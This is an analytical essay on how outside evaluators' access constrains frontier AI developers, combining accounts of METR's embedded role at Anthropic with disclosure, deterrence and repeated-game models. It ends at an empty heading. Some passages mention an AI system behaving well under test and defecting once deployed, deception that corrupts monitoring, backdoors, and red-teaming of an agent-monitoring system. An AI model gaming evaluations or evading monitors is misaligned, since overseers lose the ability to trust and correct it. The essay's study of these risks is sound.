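# How External Audit Access Constrains AI Developers, and Whether Partial Openness Is Stable

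## Kinds of outside access to an AI developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know far more about those models than outsiders do. They hold the models, the training data, the results of internal tests and the records of who decided to release what. Over the past few years, several have let outsiders see some of this material. An outside evaluator is a person or body, not on the developer's staff, that tests its models or examines its practices. The usual arrangement is partial openness, in which selected evaluators see some non-public information and the developer keeps a say over scope, access or publication. Developers cite the results as evidence that their models are safe enough to release, so it matters whether giving evaluators access changes what developers do, and whether developers will keep giving it.

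In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted six embedded evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it kept a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it granted the access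 because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on safety.

A separate METR assessment, published on 5 November 2026, illustrates what readers get from such terms. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding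 depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic can now truthfully say that outsiders have assessed it. The public has a new conclusion from people with less to gain from a flattering answer, though the public has no means of checking it. It is much harder to see whether Anthropic trains, tests or releases its models any differently.

### Evaluation, review and audit

Press reports use "evaluation", "review" and "audit" almost interchangeably. They promise different things.

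An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR lists pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A review is an outsider's judgement of a report or argument that the developer wrote. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about catastrophic risk from models automating research. It issued a second version of the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. A reviewer can find flaws in such an argument, but the developer chooses what the argument covers.

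An audit goes further by independently verifying a developer's claims, or its practices against a standard, using non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what this would involve. They want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its flagship model. They write that frontier AI auditing, by their definition, does not yet exist. But they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their levels, while granting that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

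METR was once more cautious about calling its work an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. That early work was informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR did not regard it as meaningful oversight.

An auditor also needs something definite to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, would rather see outsiders investigate open questions and publish the evidence than verify companies' claims one by one. If the claims are that imprecise, an auditor today can establish that a company followed its release procedure, but has a much weaker basis for certifying that the procedure makes the model safe.

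### The main evaluators

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and now runs evaluations, reviews and on-site tests. Apollo Research, based in the UK, evaluates models for developers as a third party. METR reports that two people, one of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with the lowest of the company's three tiers of access. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release.

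### What a developer can open

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Developers can make this access more useful without exposing the model's internals. They can provide checkpoints (snapshots from different points in training), a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or the chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. They can also let the evaluator switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. When a model refuses or answers wrongly, these additions help the evaluator tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard is hiding it.

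Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text, or some of the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes an input. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access shows the evaluator all the activations, as well as the gradients, which show how small changes to the model would alter its performance. The evaluator can then retrain the model towards a goal it chooses. The developer can allow all of this without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because the evaluator can work on the developer's premises or through an interface to its servers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had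 tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

The boundaries are not firm. Charnock and colleagues class logits, the raw scores behind the log-probabilities, as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues list them alongside black-box access at the lowest of their levels. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it gave "grey-box access" unless the developer also itemises what it provided.

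Access to information varies just as widely. A developer might name the topics it excluded from its training data, or let evaluators search the dataset under supervision. It might provide full transcripts of its internal tests, or only answer yes-or-no questions about them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take that on trust, but could have checked it if it had been given transcripts.

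Time may be the easiest kind of access to restrict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Ample access of one kind also does not make up for limited access of another. For example, a complete description of the dataset will not expose a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) if the evaluator can only sample outputs.

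Besides access to the model, an auditor of a company needs incident reports, meeting minutes, decision logs, interviews with staff, and records of how the company used its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues explain this need using the term "abstraction error", which means that an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, the public model may be well behaved while staff use a riskier one internally. A change to a filter or a tool can make an earlier result obsolete. The public service may also be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly defended server, from which a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

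Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that can watch their tests can prepare its next model for them, which makes the score meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing methods protect these secrets poorly.

### Two scales of access and assurance

In January 2026, two groups of researchers published scales with confusingly similar abbreviations. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

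| Level | Typical engagement | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Standard tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
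| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, detailed safety documents, interviews across departments | The developer's own test results hold up, and staff followed the release procedure | Secret training runs; trouble in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware supply |
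| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The important change comes at AAL-3, where the auditor begins trying to rule out that the company is lying. Up to AAL-2, the auditor looks for error and negligence and assumes that the company is not actively lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought neither of the top two levels was feasible when they wrote. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the top level. Their co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research,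 so the scale is partly the evaluators' own assessment of the value of their work, though it is frank about how little assurance AAL-1 provides.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic has features of AAL-2, such as access to internal documents and contact with staff. It cannot be AAL-3 while Anthropic keeps whole categories of information off limits, because that level requires authority to examine anything.

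Charnock and colleagues use three levels, AL1 to AL3, to describe the access an evaluator received for a test of dangerous capabilities. AL1 combines black-box access with mostly basic information and at least 20 business days. It supports only basic assurance, because the evaluator will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's own tests. The evaluator can then fine-tune the model, repeat measurements and test particular safeguards, which makes a finding of "no dangerous capability" more credible. AL3 provides white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 days, and should support the most accurate estimate of what the model could do at its worst. Some evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 requires.

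A high score on this scale does not imply a high score on the other. For example, an evaluator could have full access to one model's internals, at AL3, and know nothing about a second model that only the company's staff use.

### How access could constrain a developer

Access affects a developer's conduct only if something connects what the evaluator sees to what the developer does. There are five plausible ways this could happen.

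Detection is the most direct way that outside access constrains a developer. The evaluator finds a flaw that the developer missed, and the developer fixes it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK AISI and the US CAISI that revealed safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. Detection works best when the developer wanted the fix anyway, and less well when acting on the finding would mean months of delay.

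Outside scrutiny can deter a developer even if the evaluator finds no problems. The same paper suggests that a developer that expects scrutiny may invest in safeguards earlier. But the prospect of scrutiny deters only if the evaluator could find a problem and the developer would face consequences for it. A developer that picks its evaluator and sets the scope of the evaluation has some control over both. Deterrence is also hard to document, because when it works there is no problem to report.

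Publishing evidence lets customers, competitors, legislators and other scientists examine it. Cotra adds that it also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Redactions weaken public access more than any other kind, because even if the evaluator knows everything, the public still has to take its word for what was redacted.

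An audit can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, which Brundage and colleagues present as a reason for companies to welcome one. But the audit report could also count against a company that was warned and released the model anyway. A well-advised developer might therefore invite scrutiny where it expects to pass and keep awkward subjects out of scope.

The last route is through the developer's own staff. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. In 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting tests short to keep up with competitors. An employee who wants to delay a release can cite an outside finding as well as their own opinion.

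Where these routes work well enough, they produce accountability, meaning that the developer must answer to outsiders for its conduct and faces consequences if its answer is inadequate. Outside scrutiny can instead act as a reputational shield, raising trust in a developer without changing its conduct or exposing its failings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) suspects that METR's scrutiny is such a shield, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The difference is large because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

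Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, but detecting and publicizing problems does not require that power. The same arrangement can shield a developer on one subject and put real pressure on it on another. The developer's conduct distinguishes the two cases. Signs of real pressure include a delayed release, a rebuilt safeguard, or a damaging passage left in the published text.

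Partial openness is stable if, after an unfavourable finding, the developer does not withdraw it and no legal duty replaces it. Withdrawal would reduce access, while a legal duty would take control of access away from the developer. Years of cordial reviews would be weak evidence of stability, because the developer would have had no reason to end them.

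## Economic models of partial disclosure and auditing

Under partial openness, a developer decides, within limits, which facts outsiders see, so it can try to hide unflattering ones. Economists showed in 1981 that a sceptical enough audience can make this control worthless, and they have spent much of the time since explaining why real firms still withhold so much. Their models mostly concern people selling goods or shares. Here the seller is an AI developer, "quality" is the safety of its models and practices, and the buyers are the customers, investors, legislators, future employees and others the developer wants to impress.

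### Why silence should not pay

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may withhold it, but may not lie about it. A buyer should assume that an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

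Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. Once they do, the average among those still silent drops to 2.45, and the next group reveals its grades. Economists call this process unravelling. It continues until only the worst student, who gains nothing either way, is left.

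In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who picks which facts to show a customer, if communication is free and the customer can notice when the salesman withholds something. Grossman's result also requires statements that are easy to check. A diamond's weight is easy to check, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to test. Developers make safety claims of both kinds. A score on a named test is like the diamond's weight, while a claim that a model is unlikely to escape human control is closer to the doctor's claim, if Cotra is right about how imprecise such claims are.

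Companies often withhold even facts that others could check. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which tests disclosure rules in a market for AI systems, notes that when food labels are voluntary, makers of healthy products print the nutritional facts and makers of unhealthy ones often do not. It predicts the same for model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models.

### When disclosure is costly

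The simplest explanation for silence is that disclosure costs something. Robert Verrecchia built this into a model in 1983, and Smith gives a simplified version. Let quality be uniform on 0 to 1, so that every value in between is equally likely, and let disclosure cost an amount c. A developer of quality x that discloses ends up with x − c. If everyone below some threshold T stays silent, outsiders value a silent developer at the average of that group, which is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two:

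T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If disclosing costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent. A developer at 0.15 would net 0.05 by disclosing but gets 0.10 by staying silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no developer discloses.

For an AI developer, the costs of disclosure include staff time, lost trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers. Verrecchia's model assumes that the cost is the same whatever the news, and Smith notes that this assumption is commonly criticized. For AI it is probably wrong in an unhelpful direction, because alarming news can be especially dangerous to publish, as with detailed evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon.

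Smith also concludes from the model that spending on disclosure gains developers nothing as a group, because outsiders who reason correctly value them correctly on average with or without it. Each developer would have preferred to commit in advance never to disclose. If outsiders want the information for reasons that do not affect a developer's valuation, they cannot count on developers to disclose enough of it.

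### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

Cost cannot explain why managers also withhold facts that would be harmless to release, such as a private forecast of the year's earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) attributes this to the audience's uncertainty about whether managers have anything to disclose. Managers without a forecast cannot prove that they have none.

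Take quality as uniform on 0 to 1 again and make disclosure free. A developer holds verifiable evidence of its own quality with probability p. Those with good evidence publish it. Those with evidence below a threshold t stay silent, and they blend in with developers that have no evidence. The silent group therefore has two parts:

- developers without evidence, who make up 1 − p of all developers and have average quality 1/2;
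- developers hiding bad evidence, who make up pt of all developers and have average quality t/2.

Outsiders value silence at the average of the whole group:

V = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer exactly at the threshold gets t by publishing and V by keeping quiet, so V = t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

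The threshold is 0.39 at p = 0.6 and 0.24 at p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, it falls to zero and full unravelling returns. The same formulas give the number of developers that are hiding something.

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (p) | Silent below (t) | Share of all developers hiding evidence | Share of silent developers hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 23% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
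| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 hardly changes how many developers conceal evidence, because more of them have evidence to conceal. But the evidence has to be worse before a developer benefits from hiding it, and readers have much more reason to be suspicious when a developer discloses nothing.

A developer could admit an evaluator and keep the right to redact its report, but let the evaluator announce that the developer removed material evidence. A reader who sees this announcement knows that the evidence exists, so p is 1 for that reader. If the announcement were certain to follow every concealment, readers would assign a value of t/2 to a developer that conceals evidence. A developer at the threshold could get t by publishing, so it would publish, and the threshold would unravel to zero.

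An evaluator who sees only part of the company will miss some concealments. Say it catches and announces half of them, and p is 0.6. Concealing then brings t/2 half the time and the value of unflagged silence the other half, so the threshold solves

t = ½(t/2) + ½(0.2 + 0.15t²)/(0.4 + 0.3t).

The threshold falls from 0.39 to 0.29. The original model gives the lower threshold when p is about 0.83. The developer behaves as though outsiders had become much surer that it has evidence, even though the evaluator has revealed nothing about the content of that evidence.

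This works only if the announcement separates serious redactions from routine ones. If a developer redacts its model architecture from every report, every report will say "something was redacted" and readers will learn to ignore it. A right like METR's at Anthropic, to say whether a finding depends significantly on redacted material, is more useful. Even then, publication may harm the developer in ways beyond embarrassment, so Verrecchia's threshold applies, and a developer with an honest security worry and one with a bad result can both choose to redact.

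Information from other sources can make a developer more or less open. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can lead a sender to disclose less and can leave the audience worse off. When concealment is costly instead, better outside information encourages disclosure. This is a further argument for the right to flag redactions, which makes concealment costly. Leaks also complicate the disclosure decision. Guttman and Kremer (2024) model news that may be real or fake and is more likely to be accurate when the manager holds information. Their model has two disclosure thresholds instead of one, and between them the manager discloses only some of the time.

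### When an audit deters misconduct

So far a developer's safety has been a fixed fact, and the only choice was whether to reveal it. An audit should also affect conduct. Consider a developer tempted to skip a safety test that it promised to run. The prospect of an audit deters it if

coverage × detection × publication × loss > gain.

Coverage is the chance that the evaluator looks at the relevant part of the company, and detection is the chance that it then finds the problem. Publication is the chance that the finding reaches people who can penalize the developer, and loss is the size of that penalty.

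For illustration, suppose coverage is 0.5, detection 0.6, publication 0.5 and the loss 100. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, so a developer that gains 20 by skipping the test will skip it. If publication rises to 0.9, the expected loss becomes 27, which is enough to deter the developer even though the evaluator has no more access and no better tests. With the other numbers fixed, publication has to exceed two-thirds to deter the developer.

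*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to data protection law, without the publication term. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. Any given fault therefore has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. The three-year figure assumes that every control is equally likely to be inspected each year. A developer that keeps one subject permanently out of scope faces no risk of detection on that subject, however many audits it undergoes.

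Multiplying the terms also assumes they are independent, but a redaction right makes publication depend on what the evaluator finds. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 findings, and the developer allows the 90 harmless ones to be published and redacts the 10 damaging ones. The developer can report a 90% publication rate, but the rate for damaging findings, which is the one that matters for deterrence, is zero.

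The developer's own estimate of the odds of being caught also matters. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people deciding whether to game an automated decision system under threat of audit. They respond to the actual audit rate if the auditor publicly commits to it, and to their own estimate of it if inspections are hidden. An evaluator that searches hard but has never published anything damaging may therefore deter very little.

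In theory, a large enough loss makes up for weak detection, but this helps little with frontier developers, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and an evaluator does not set the loss. Larger penalties can also lead inspectors to inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in games where an inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. A heavier penalty makes violations less tempting, so the inspector can inspect less often and still deter them. In equilibrium, the rate of good behaviour depends only on the inspector's payoffs. In laboratory experiments, higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

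### When the threat of audit reduces disclosure

Deterring one kind of misconduct does not determine what the developer does instead. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) study a firm with two activities, each of which is either an environmental success or a failure. The firm may or may not know the results, and it can withhold what it knows but cannot lie. An activist tries to punish the firm only for announcing a success while withholding a known failure. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as this selective disclosure of good news. The firm stops greenwashing altogether once the expected penalty equals the most it could gain, which is the deterrence condition again.

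In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm that knows of one success and one failure can publish both, publish only the success, or say nothing. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and outsiders give each activity an 80% chance of success and the firm a 50% chance of knowing any given result. With no penalty, publishing only the success brings the firm a value of 1.67, while publishing both brings 1, so the firm greenwashes. If an activist raises the expected penalty for greenwashing to 1, publishing only the success is worth 0.8, which is less than publishing both. But saying nothing is worth 1.27, because outsiders think well of the firm and cannot tell whether it has any results. The firm therefore stays silent, and the public no longer learns even about the success.

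A firm with a worse reputation, whose chance of success outsiders put at 50%, would instead publish both results, because silence would be worth about 0.67. With a penalty this high, a firm publishes both results if outsiders put its chance of success below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the firm knows a given result. This threshold is 0.67 when θ is 0.5 and 0.91 when θ is 0.9. The well-regarded firm in the example would therefore publish both results if outsiders were confident that it knew them.

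Lyon and Maxwell have some evidence for the prediction about firms with poor prospects. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. The evidence that well-regarded firms stay quiet is weaker, and includes interviews in which managers worried that publicising their good deeds would look self-serving. The model also simplifies the activist, who punishes hypocrisy and ignores harm. If critics of AI developers likewise attack a company over the gaps in its safety report but ignore a company that published none, careful developers will learn to publish less.

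A less obvious implication of the model, and perhaps a more important one for AI, is that the firm gains nothing by measuring its own record. Measurement does not raise its expected value, and once outsiders know that it measures, they take its silence as a sign of bad results. In the terms of Dye's model, a firm keeps p low by not measuring. A developer that never tests whether its model would sabotage research has no sabotage results to withhold. An evaluator with the time and access to run its own tests can obtain those results anyway, but a reviewer of the developer's report cannot.

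### Evaluators who need clients

These models assume an evaluator that wants to reveal the truth. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri modeled a profit-seeking certifier that tests quality perfectly and chooses what to disclose. If quality is uniform on 0 to 1, a monopoly certifier can charge a fee just under 0.5 and reveal only that the seller came to it. Buyers assume that any seller without a certificate is worthless and value every certified seller at the average, 0.5, so every seller pays and the certifier keeps nearly all of that value. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure.

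Research on credit ratings gives more reason to worry about competition. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a client who sees several ratings and publishes only the best. Every agency in the model is honest, but the published rating is still biased upward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rating is independently and equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The better of two ratings is then 5 points too high on average, and the best of three is 7.5 points too high. The bias grows with the number of agencies. It also grows when a product is harder to assess, because honest ratings of it differ more. If the errors were only 2 points, the better of two ratings would be 1 point too high on average.

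*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that are willing to inflate ratings. They do so more when many investors take ratings at face value and when a later failure would do little harm to the agency's reputation. The ratings models disagree with Lizzeri because they make different assumptions about audience and timing. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier fixes its disclosure rule in advance, and buyers draw the right inference from what they are not shown. In the ratings models, the client decides whether to publish a rating after seeing it, and some investors do not correct for that.

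Frontier AI resembles a complex security. Evaluators disagree about methods, results depend on the prompter's skill, and readers rarely know how many evaluators a developer approached. The last of these is a form of Dye's problem and has the same remedy. If developers had to name each evaluator before testing began, readers would notice a missing report.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an existing conflict of interest in companies that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. These companies are tempted to design tests that suit their clients. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may become rubber stamps. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but say there is too little evidence to recommend any of these options yet.

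What regulators are paid for may matter more than who pays them. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a government that pays private AI regulators. If it pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, the market for regulators becomes unstable. If it pays them unless they miss unsafe behaviour, the market is stable and companies take more care. The model relies on a vigilant government to discover what the regulators missed.

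Simulation has not yet added much. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) made its evaluator a company that relied on submission fees and money from funders. One of its hypotheses was that this would shift market share towards developers that invest in safety. That did not happen in the runs where language models played the roles, but there were only two such runs.

### Models built for AI auditing

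The newer models are built specifically for AI. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who must divide limited attention among several kinds of harm. The auditor announces this division in advance and sees only statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the audit data. The developer spends a fixed harm-reduction budget to minimise the sum of its own costs and the harm the audit is likely to detect. It therefore focuses on the categories the audit observes well and leaves harm in the others.

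Burnat and Davidson proved that a developer that concentrates on what the audit sees best does more harm, weighted by how poorly the audit sees it, than one that splits its effort evenly. The proof covers a narrow case in which the developer spends its whole budget on two equally harmful categories, and the one that is harder to observe is at least as important after adjusting for observability. Outside that case, the effect can go either way. In their example with three categories, the first is three times as important as each of the others. Equal attention leaves about 84% of the original harm in every category. Concentrating on the first leaves 69% there and 95% in the other two, which lowers total harm, weighted by importance, from 4.19 to 3.97. A blind spot can therefore reduce total harm if the auditor chooses where to put it, but under partial openness the developer, which has different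 priorities, also influences that choice.

Nobody has yet tested whether real developers shift their effort this way. The model also assumes that the developer doesn't tamper with the statistics. Frontier developers usually run the servers, supply the version of the AI model being tested, and choose which documents evaluators read. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with a scheme that penalises companies for misstating how their AI systems will perform. A company that controls how outcomes are judged can corrupt the judgments the scheme relies on, and the paper concedes that no statistical method fixes this, so the judge has to be independent.

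Other assumptions also fit frontier AI poorly. In the disclosure models the audience pays for quality, so suspicion costs the seller money. But a firm that buys a coding assistant cares mainly whether it writes good code, and much of the harm that worries safety researchers would fall on people who never bought anything. A developer can stay silent about such harm and lose few customers. Pressure to disclose then has to come from legislators, staff or investors, who react more slowly and less predictably than prices do. The audience also needs to be able to estimate p and the range of quality reasonably well. With only a handful of frontier developers, and no long record of which safety problems turned out to be real, outsiders have little basis for either estimate. Most of the models also describe a single encounter, whereas a developer and its evaluator usually expect to deal with each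 other again.

The hardest assumption to defend in disclosure models is that disclosed evidence is true. Unlike ordinary goods, an AI system may behave differently when it is inspected. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models the AI system as a player in a game. The evaluator tests one copy of the system, and if that copy behaves well, a second copy is deployed. If the system can tell testing from deployment, it can comply in the test and defect afterwards. A developer could then disclose every result it has to an evaluator who is free to publish, and both could still be sincerely mistaken about how the system will behave once deployed.

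## Theories of whether partial openness lasts

Models of a single evaluation leave out the developer's threat to withdraw access. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside access depends on the developer's discretion. A developer that dislikes one report can therefore refuse the next evaluation, and the evaluator knows this while writing. Whether access lasts depends on when a developer would rather accept a bad report than shut the evaluator out.

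### Access as a repeated choice

Suppose a developer gains b in every period in which outsiders see it as open. The gain might come from easier sales, better recruits or friendlier legislators. The developer discounts the future by δ, so a gain next period is worth δ times the same gain now. An evaluator is about to publish a report that would cost the developer K. The developer can stop the report by withdrawing access, but it then loses all the later gains, which are worth

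bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + … = bδ/(1 − δ).

Withdrawing may also bring a penalty P, such as hostile press coverage or a claim for breach of contract. The developer tolerates the report only if

bδ/(1 − δ) + P > K.

If b = 2 and δ = 0.8 (invented numbers), the later gains are worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8, so the developer tolerates reports that harm it by up to 8. If withdrawal itself causes a loss of 5, that limit rises to 13.

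| Discount factor (δ) | Costliest report tolerated, no penalty | Costliest report tolerated, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 23 |

A developer that thinks the next year will decide its race with rivals gives little weight to later years (a low δ), so a modest embarrassment is enough to make it withdraw audit access.

The condition changes if the evaluator can publish regardless of what the developer does. The developer then can't avoid the loss from the current report, so it considers the losses it expects from later ones. If each period brings a 10% chance of a report that causes a loss of 30, the expected loss is 3 per period against a gain of 2. With δ at 0.8, continuing is worth (2 − 3) × 4 = −4, so the developer leaves unless it would lose more than 4 by leaving. Under these terms, a bad report ends access only if it makes the developer more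 pessimistic about the next one.

Developers' written promises have done little to raise P. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave all of them zero for committing to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Promises to use outside evaluators at all are loosely worded. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Either company could cut access sharply without breaking its promise. The public commitments that both companies' chief executives made in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators would be more embarrassing to abandon.

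### Why evaluators soften their reports

Suppose an evaluator has a finding that would do the developer 10 units of harm, and the developer will tolerate only 8. The evaluator can publish in full and lose its access, or tone the report down to 8. If it is unsure of the limit, it will leave a margin and perhaps publish a report that does 6. Access then survives because it constrains the developer less, and outsiders see an unbroken record of cooperation. A penalty for withdrawing access can change what the public reads even if the developer never incurs it. If withdrawal would do the developer 5 units of harm, the limit rises to 13 and the evaluator can publish everything without losing access.

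Economists have worked out a similar bargain between newspapers and the people who feed them stories. In the model of Garcia-Pires, Kind and Sørgard (2012), in *News Sources and Media Bias*, a source gives a paper a story in each period and asks it to leave some facts out. If the paper prints them anyway, the source never speaks to it again. Printing everything sells the most copies today, but keeping the source brings more stories later. The most the paper will leave out is

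δ × (extra copies sold by the full story) / (copies lost per omitted fact).

Suppose a story with ten facts sells 100 extra copies if printed in full, and 10 fewer for each fact omitted. A newspaper with a discount factor of δ = 0.8 will omit up to eight facts, because it values 20 extra copies in every period as much as 100 copies once. A less patient newspaper, with δ = 0.5, will omit at most five. Patience therefore makes an evaluator more willing to withhold criticism, even though it also makes a developer more tolerant of it.

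Competition can make the softening worse. Suppose the newspaper normally sells 100 copies and would lose an eighth of those sales if the source took its stories to a rival. It will then omit nine facts instead of eight. But Garcia-Pires and colleagues also find cases in which the source talks only if there are competing newspapers, because it can't trust a monopoly newspaper to leave enough out. A developer with several evaluators to choose from might likewise open up sooner and receive gentler reports. But the newspapers in the model care only about sales. A nonprofit evaluator that cares most about warning the public has more reason to publish and accept the consequences, at least when the finding is serious.

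An obviously lenient evaluator is of no use to a developer. *Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias* (Eraslan and Özertürk, 2016) models a politician who decides whether to admit a journalist. Favourable coverage wins votes only if the public thinks the journalist is honest, but the politician expects such coverage only from a journalist he privately thinks is pliable. A journalist can keep both reputations under certain conditions, including that the public learns little from other sources. If that carries over to AI, independent tests and leaks add information and also make it harder for an evaluator with special access to appear strict in public while reassuring the developer in private.

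### Widening, collapse or ceremony

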